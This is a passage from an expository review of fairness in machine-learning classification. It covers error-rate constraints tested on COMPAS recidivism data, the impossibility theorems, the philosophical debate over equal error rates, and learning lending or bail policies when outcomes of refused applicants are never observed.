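| False positives only | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| False negatives only | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

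Constraining false negatives alone more than doubled the false positive gap. To identify more of the actual positives in the worse-served group, the classifier also had to label many more of that group's actual negatives as positive. Users who constrain only the error they consider most important can therefore make the other error rate much less equal between groups.

The 2019 rerun of this test had worse results. With both constraints, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.58. The classifier made the groups' error rates nearly equal by accepting almost everyone, including 80% of the people it should have rejected in one group and 85% in the other.

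### Results on COMPAS

The real data concerned criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Courts there used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The journalists published their data, and Zafar and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the records of 5,278 black and white defendants. The positive class is the unfavourable one, a prediction that the person will reoffend within two years.

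Without constraints, their classifier was 66.8% accurate. Its false positive rate was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and its false negative rate was 0.31 for black defendants and 0.61 for white defendants. Its errors therefore tended to be too harsh on black defendants and too lenient on white ones. The table compares this classifier with three attempts to equalise both rates. Gaps are the black rate minus the white rate.

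| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 |
| Covariance constraints | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Heavier penalties for selected mistakes | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The covariance method removed most of the disparity and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Post-processing removed nearly all of it but lowered accuracy by more than two points. The remaining method, a simple baseline that Zafar and colleagues devised for comparison, retrains the classifier with growing penalties for mistakes about the worse-off group. It did about as well as the covariance method on these data but often failed on the artificial data. Zafar and colleagues thought the covariance method left a gap because the training set was small (2,639 people). In 2019, with the corrected formula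 and a larger share of the data for training, they reduced the gaps to −0.02 and −0.03 at 65.4% accuracy.

Suppose a court had only the unconstrained classifier's yes-or-no predictions and used post-processing to equalise both error rates. Given the error rates above, the most accurate adjustment would relabel a random 39% of the black defendants rated high-risk, making them low-risk, and a random 5% of the white defendants rated low-risk, making them high-risk. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 21% and a false negative rate of 58%, and accuracy would fall to about 62%. If the court also had the underlying scores, it could get a better result by relabelling the people closest to the threshold.

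Every classifier in the COMPAS test used race as an input, so in 2017 Zafar and colleagues had shown only on artificial data that they could avoid disparate treatment and disparate mistreatment together. In 2019 they tested this on real records of 5,832 pedestrians whom New York police had stopped. With both error constraints, the classifier was 72.6% accurate when it used race and 64.2% accurate when it did not. This large drop in accuracy fits Lipton and colleagues' argument for using the sensitive attribute openly.

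Later evidence also favours post-processing where the law allows it. Cruz and Hardt (2024) evaluated thousands of models and found that none of the other methods they tested offered a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found in eight evaluations from different fields that post-processing usually helped where the original disparity was large. But on agricultural data with almost no disparity, it raised the gap in favourable decisions from 0.009 to 0.031.

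COMPAS is a poor test of a method that depends on ground truth, because the data record whether police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor drug crimes. If police arrest a higher share of black offenders, some white defendants counted as false positives did reoffend but weren't caught. Equalising the recorded error rates could then leave the true ones unequal. Bao and colleagues (2021) criticised the use of such data sets as fairness benchmarks, citing measurement errors and differences between the benchmark task and real court decisions. Researchers still use COMPAS, for example in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*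 (2025).

### The impossibility results

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered ProPublica with a different measure, and both sides' figures were correct. Among defendants the tool rated high-risk, about the same share of black and white people reoffended. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), or one minus the false discovery rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. If p is a group's base rate, here the share of its members who reoffend, then

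FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In her version of the Florida data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups. The formula then gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%. No change to the tool can remove this difference while the other two rates stay equal, because it comes entirely from p.

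Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration, so that among people with a score of 30%, for instance, 30% of each group reoffend. They also require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. C3, the classifier that misjudged four of six pedestrians, equalises all five error measures, but the base rates in that example are equal, since two thirds of the men and two thirds of the women carried weapons.

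Zafar and colleagues accepted these results but replied that it is still worth finding out how close a classifier can come. However, Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that even approximate fairness on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so in most real cases someone has to choose which conditions to prioritize.

Chouldechova gives a reason to choose equal error rates when a high score brings a harsher penalty. In her example, the false positive rate is 0.35 for black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average 0.18 years, or about nine weeks, longer than white defendants who would not have. But she warned in the paper's first version, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), that error rates can be equal overall but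 unequal among people with similar criminal records.

In a recent reply, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) question the assumption that base rates are fixed. They model people who decide whether to obey a rule in light of the likely consequences. An authority can first equalise the error rates and then adjust the penalties until both groups comply equally often, which makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. But people in different groups may then face different fines for the same finding, so the inequality moves from the decisions to their consequences.

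### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates even when they conflict with no other fairness criterion. They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%, whatever their group.

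Such a rule usually produces unequal error rates. Suppose that in group A, 50 people have a 60% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 20% risk, while in group B, 20 people have the higher risk and 80 the lower. The judge detains everyone with a 60% risk. In group A, 60 people would not reoffend and the judge detains 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, 72 would not reoffend and the judge detains 8 of them, a rate of 11%. The judge could raise group B's rate to 33% by also detaining 20 of its members whose risk is only 20%, but this would help nobody in group A. The alternative is to release people in group A whose risk is as high as that of people detained in group B.

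This is the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates depend on people far from the threshold as well as on where the threshold lies. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel found in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) that it also affects comparisons of success rates. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that police could even lower their false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool then rates low-risk.

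The argument is convincing if the risk estimates are sound, but whether they are is often disputed. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe how a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by considering an applicant's neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. Creditworthy people in poor areas would be refused loans under a single threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel would fix the estimates without constraining the error rates. Equalized odds instead puts pressure on the bank to find better information, though some applicants are worse off until it does.

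The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, used a thought experiment in which the chances are known exactly. People receive coins marked with their true chance of landing heads, and each person is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Room A has 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125, and room B has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin marked above 0.5. If the coins land heads as often as their markings imply, ten people in each room get heads. But the false positive rates are 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Hedden argues that nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, so equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. The example violates all of the eleven statistical criteria he considers except calibration. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine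 learning*, also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Hedden qualifies his conclusion, conceding that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not affect how people behave. Deborah Hellman (2020) defends a related use of error rates. As Hedden describes her position, a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates may be a sign of unfairness, because it suggests that the two kinds of mistake are weighted differently for different groups. For the unconstrained COMPAS classifier, that ratio is 1.1 for black defendants and 0.3 for white defendants.

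Other replies question whether Hedden's coin example carries over to real decisions, such as those made in courts. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that his case does not apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that some criteria he rejects may be necessary for some of these systems. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, hold that no single example can settle that question, since calibration may be a requirement in one setting and not in another.

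On this evidence, error rates are more useful for auditing a system than for training one. A large gap between groups is a good reason to check the labels, features and thresholds. Constraining a classifier to close the gap without knowing its cause can lead to detaining low-risk people or make the classifier worse for everyone.

### Preference-based fairness

Zafar, Valera and colleagues soon proposed an alternative to parity of any kind in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017). They borrowed from economics the idea of a division in which nobody envies anybody else's share. Each group may have its own classifier, and "preferred treatment" requires that this classifier give the group at least as many favourable decisions as another group's would. "Preferred impact" requires that each group do at least as well as it would if all groups received favourable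 decisions at equal rates. The groups' rates may then differ, as long as equalising them would leave no group better off. On artificial data, a classifier with equal rates was 57% accurate, while one with preferred impact was 76% accurate and gave both groups more favourable decisions. The gains were smaller on Adult and COMPAS, and on Adult a classifier that met both conditions was slightly less accurate than one with equal rates. Separate classifiers also involve disparate treatment, and a group can prefer its own classifier even though some of its members would do better under the other. The researchers acknowledge that equality may be the right goal in some settings.

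## Learning to decide when refused people leave no outcome

The training methods in both 2017 papers need a label for every past case. A bank has no labels for the applicants it refuses, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Data with this gap have selective labels, a term that Kilbertus and colleagues took from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail, and employers with people they don't hire.

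The missing outcomes belong mostly to people whom the old rule rated badly, so they are not a random sample. If the bank was wrong about these people, its records contain no sign of the mistake.

### Policies and their value

Kilbertus and colleagues describe a decision process as a policy π, which gives a person with features x and sensitive attribute z a probability π(x, z) of a favourable decision. A deterministic policy uses only the probabilities 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 − c, a default costs it c, and a refusal earns nothing, so the policy's utility per applicant is

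E[π(x, z)(P(Y = 1 | x, z) − c)]

The number c is the repayment rate at which the bank breaks even. If c = 0.7, a loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying earns 0.1 on average, and a loan to someone with a 60% chance loses 0.1. The formula leaves out the harm of refusing a person who would have repaid, because nobody could calculate it from the records.

To make the policy fair, the researchers subtract a penalty and maximise

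utility − (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)²

In the main version, b₀ and b₁ are the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for a gap between them. Rates of 60% and 40% give a penalty of 0.02λ per applicant. The method doesn't need a surrogate like the decision boundary covariance, because when a policy outputs probabilities, the acceptance rates change smoothly with its parameters and training can follow their slope.

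If the bank knew everyone's chance of repaying, the best policy would be a deterministic threshold, possibly a different one for each group. In practice the bank has to estimate those chances from the loans it has made.

### How a strict rule can survive retraining

Suppose a bank has refused everyone with a credit score below 600, although 80% of the people between 550 and 600 would repay. Its records contain no outcomes from that range. A new rule that keeps refusing these people therefore does exactly as well on the records as one that accepts them, and the bank can't learn which is better by collecting more records under the old rule.

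Proposition 1 generalises this example. If the old rule refuses a group of people who would repay often enough to be worth lending to, at least one rule that looks optimal on the collected data is worse than the true optimum. The proposition shows only that such a rule exists, so a learner may still choose a better one, for example by extrapolating correctly from higher scores.

Proposition 2 concerns a bank that repeatedly retrains on data from its earlier rules. The researchers call an update "non-exploring" if the new rule approves nobody whom the previous rule would have refused. A bank that starts out too strict and makes only such updates can never reach the best rule. Formally, if the chance of an exploring update in round t is at most δ_t, the probability that the bank has still not reached the best rule after all the rounds is at least 1 minus the sum of the δ_t. With a 0.1% chance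 in each of 50 rounds, that probability is at least 95%.

How often this applies depends on the learner. Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind "error based" methods, which change a rule only when it misjudges a training case, and they conclude that such methods are bound to fail with deterministic thresholds. But a method of this kind is certain to leave the rule alone only if it finds no errors, which for a lender means that every accepted borrower repaid. Real lenders see defaults, and logistic regression predicts a repayment rate for every score, including scores it has never seen, so it can reverse a refusal. (A corollary meant to cover the error-free case assumes a rule with no errors in the whole population. Without a fairness penalty, such a rule would already be the best one.)

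### Exploring policies and inverse weights

An exploring policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of a favourable decision. The chance can be small, and the selection need not be random. For example, a bank could accept every twentieth applicant it would otherwise refuse. Deciding every case by coin flip would also qualify, but the researchers reject that as too costly or unethical.

The bank then corrects for the uneven chances by weighting each observed outcome by 1/π₀(x, z), where π₀ is the policy that collected the data. Someone who had a 10% chance of a loan counts ten times, standing in for nine similar people who were probably refused. The estimated utility of any other policy π is

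(1/N) Σ π(x_i, z_i)(y_i − c)/π₀(x_i, z_i)

The sum runs over the people who got loans, and N is the number who applied. (The paper's formula averages over accepted people only, which inflates the result.)

Take c = 0.7 and 1,000 low-score applicants, of whom the bank accepts 10% at random. If 80 of those 100 people repay, the estimated gain from lending to all 1,000 is

(80 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.7) × 10 = 100 units

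A strict lender never discovers this. If only 50 of the 100 had repaid, the bank would have lost 20 units on the experiment and learned that it was right to be strict.

Proposition 4 states that data from any exploring policy are enough to find policies whose value is as close to the optimum as desired. In the proof, these policies accept everyone the best rule accepts and a fraction 1/n of everyone else, with n increasing without limit. The result assumes unlimited data. With 100 loans, the estimate of 100 units has a standard error of about 40. If the bank had accepted only 1% of the applicants, each outcome would have a weight of 100 and the standard error would be about 130.

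The researchers tested two kinds of exploring policy. A logistic policy uses the logistic regression curve to turn each person's score into a probability of acceptance. It therefore rejects some applicants who are predicted to repay, including 12% of those who score +2, which loses good loans and is hard to justify to the applicants. A semi-logistic policy accepts everyone predicted to repay (a score of zero or more) and uses the logistic probability only for lower scores, so chance can only help people who would otherwise be refused.

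During training, the bank repeatedly lends under one policy for a while, records the outcomes, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the weighted estimate of utility minus the penalty. Each new policy also explores, so the next batch of data still covers every kind of applicant.

### Simulations with credit scores and court records

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank to show the harm a strict starting threshold can do. They used data on FICO credit scores, which are widely used in American lending, and drew 10,000 scores from a population that was 80% white and 20% black. They set c = 0.7. The bank lent to everyone above the starting threshold, fitted a logistic regression to the repayments, and used the fitted model as its new lending rule.

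Starting thresholds of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting thresholds could produce nearly optimal rules, with a smaller gap between the groups than under the most profitable rule. The useless rules also satisfied demographic parity, as does any rule that accepts everyone or no one. They failed because the model was trained only on high scorers and extrapolated badly to everyone else.

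Two tests used artificial data in which the outcome was less predictable from a simple score. In one, the chance of a good outcome rose with the score but did not follow the logistic curve. The exploring policies found the best threshold, while the deterministic rules settled on a worse one and widened the gap between the groups. In the other, good applicants fell into two separate ranges of scores. The deterministic rules found only the upper range, but the more profitable policies were also less equal between the groups. Exploration therefore does not always reduce disparity, and a decision maker who wants equal rates may still need the penalty.

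The COMPAS test used the Florida court records described earlier, with release as the favourable decision and rearrest within two years as the outcome. All methods started from a model trained on 500 complete records. At each of 200 steps, each method made release decisions for about 4,000 people drawn from the data and received outcomes only for those it released. The reported results are medians over 30 runs.

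The deterministic rule did slightly better at the beginning. The exploring policies soon overtook it, and after step 100 they had also accumulated more utility, even counting the utility they lost by exploring. The exploring policies had smaller gaps between white and other defendants throughout, even with λ = 0. A large enough λ removed the gap but lowered utility.

### What the results assume

The COMPAS simulation treats the records as complete, although court decisions about whom to release had probably also affected which outcomes were recorded. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this and say that learning about the real population would require using their policies in practice.

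They also assume no unobserved confounding, meaning that nothing outside the recorded features affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose that loan officers have lent to low-score applicants only if they had a guarantor, and that the records don't mention guarantors. If 80% of those with a guarantor repay and 50% of those without, lending to all low scorers will look profitable in the weighted estimate at c = 0.7, but the additional loans, to people without a guarantor, would lose money on average. A bank avoids this problem if an algorithm makes every decision from the recorded features, but not if it starts from its officers' past decisions.

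Finally, the population in the model is fixed, so a loan never changes anyone's later ability to repay, and applicants never change their behaviour in response to the rule.

### Error rates that cannot be measured

Selective labels also undermine the recommendation in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that lenders equalise false negative rates. A bank cannot calculate its false negative rate, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

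Suppose a bank lends to 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 45 borrowers in each group repay. The bank's repayment records are the same for both groups. But if 5 of the refused people in one group would have repaid and 30 in the other, the false negative rates are 5/50 = 10% and 30/75 = 40%. Of the five error measures Zafar and colleagues list, the bank can calculate only the false discovery rate, here the share of borrowers who default, using data on accepted people alone.

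Measuring fairness only among accepted people gives false reassurance. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the measured gap in false negative rates is always zero, because every good borrower in that sample got a loan. In their lending simulation, three fairness methods that relied on data from accepted people ended with true gaps of 30 to 41 percentage points, compared with 38 points for a method with no fairness goal.

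Their own method predicts the missing outcomes and discourages policies under which the refused people differ too much from those accepted so far. It reduced the gap to 3 points, but a starting stock of 1,000 units grew to only 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the method with no fairness goal.

An exploring policy lets the bank estimate the false negative rate. In the example with 1,000 low-score applicants, 80% of a random sample repaid, so about 720 of the 900 refused people would have repaid. The bank can check demographic parity without such an estimate, because it knows whom it accepted in each group. This makes demographic parity a convenient criterion for the 2020 paper, but it is still open to the 2017 objection that equal acceptance rates ignore who would have repaid.

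### Should prediction and decision stay separate?

Some economists and computer scientists reject building fairness into training. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that a preference for fairness should change only how people use risk estimates, for example through different thresholds for different groups, and not how they produce them. In their college admissions example, including race among the predictors could increase both equity and efficiency. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, framed the question in terms of welfare economics, with a policymaker who pursues social welfare and a designer who has private goals. On this view, the 2017 covariance constraints are a mistake because they distort the predictions.

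Kilbertus and colleagues reply that this work does not consider selective labels. When current decisions determine future data, the two stages are no longer easy to separate, because even a perfectly trained predictor can be wrong about people the bank always refuses.

The reply shows that exploration is necessary, but it could happen entirely in the decision stage. A bank could train the most accurate predictor it can on weighted data, then accept some applicants it is unsure about to learn about them. Kilbertus and colleagues nearly concede this in a footnote, noting that predictions with proper estimates of uncertainty, or with a model of the missing data, might avoid the failures they describe. Their results count against simple predictors that ignore the missing outcomes, but do little to weaken the case for separating prediction from decisions.

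### The ethics and cost of exploring

Random decisions treat people with identical records differently. Under a semi-logistic policy, chance only adds favourable decisions, so nobody with a favourable prediction is refused. But a loan can harm the borrower, since a default can damage their credit. In criminal justice, releasing a defendant whom the model classifies as dangerous may produce useful data, but it exposes other people to a risk they have not agreed to.

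Refusing to explore also does harm, because a strict rule can exclude a creditworthy group indefinitely without evidence. The argument for exploring is strongest where mistakes are small and the institution bears the consequences, as with small loans or job interviews, and weakest in decisions about bail. Kilbertus and colleagues leave the question open and call for a wider discussion of random decisions in criminal justice and for research on how to explore ethically.

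Randomness may not always be necessary. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, noted that the objective in the 2020 paper leaves out the losses made while learning, and included them in a simpler model where all applicants look alike. If future profits are worth less than present ones, the best policy is to accept everybody until the results fall below a threshold, then stop for good. The threshold starts low and rises toward c as evidence accumulates.

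For example, suppose a group's repayment rate is either 90% or 40%, with equal probability, and c = 0.7. The average rate is 65%, so each early loan loses 0.05 on average. Twenty trial loans would cost about one unit and would usually reveal the true rate. If it is 90%, the next 1,000 loans earn 200 units. Everyone who applies at the same time gets the same decision, but an unlucky start can lead the bank to permanently stop lending to a group with a high repayment rate. When Wei instead maximised long-run average profit, without discounting future profit, the best policies always kept some chance of acceptance.

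### Learning from refused applicants

In *Don't Throw It Away!* (2022), Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, including Valera and Gummadi, criticised the 2020 method as unstable because the same person could get very different decisions depending on the random starting point of the training or on when they applied. They traced this to the method learning only from accepted applicants, even though the bank also knows the features of everyone it refused.

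Their method trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's features into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the features from them. This step needs no outcomes, so it can use data from refused applicants and even from people who never applied. The network receives the sensitive attribute separately, which makes the compressed numbers less likely to contain that information. The policy then uses those numbers to make decisions.

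The table compares the two methods over 200 rounds. Utility is in hundredths of a unit per applicant, and the gap in acceptance rates is in percentage points.

| Data set | Utility, 2020 method | Utility, Rateike and colleagues | Gap, 2020 method | Gap, Rateike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3.6 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Credit | 19.4 | 20.3 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Health care use | 6.8 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 10.1 |

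On COMPAS and the health data, the gains in utility are large compared with the variation between runs, but the gains in fairness are mostly small. Results also fluctuated less between rounds. The method still needs random acceptances and inverse weights, and it assumes that true ability, which nobody observes, has the same distribution in every group. Rateike and colleagues advise users to check whether this assumption holds in their case.

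### Exploration in hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026), Li, Raymond and Bergman studied real applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company that rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs. They designed an algorithm to choose whom to interview so as to maximise the share of interviewees who would receive and accept an offer.

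The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. If one applicant's estimated chance of being hired is 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's is 25%, give or take 10, it ranks the second higher because that chance could be as high as 35%, compared with 32% for the first. This rule explores without selecting people at random, and it keeps prediction separate from decision. Li and colleagues found that it improved both the quality and the diversity of the people selected. However, they tested it on the company's past records, which include outcomes only for applicants the company had chosen to interview.

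### Populations that react, and audits without exploration

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) dropped the assumption of a fixed population in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, studying lenders whose decisions change the applicants they see later. They proved that retraining just once on only the accepted people can move a model as far from the correct one as the range of allowed models permits, even if nobody reacts to the decisions.

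Valdrighi and colleagues plan for the worst case among refused applicants. They assume a limit on how fast the chance of repayment can change as the features change. If people with a credit score of 6 repay half the time and the limit is 0.15 per point, people with a score of 5 must repay between 35% and 65% of the time. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method performed almost as well as a lender who sees every outcome. But a lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn the limit from accepted people alone. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so their method may still need some exploration.

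An auditor usually cannot order a bank to explore. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask what an auditor can prove from existing records. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in acceptance rates. In some cases, the records are enough to show that a bank's rule could be improved, whatever the missing outcomes are, and Liu and colleagues can then construct a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. This is directly relevant to American employment law, under which a plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. To find the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness exactly, they must also assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those with missing outcomes are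 no different from the rest.
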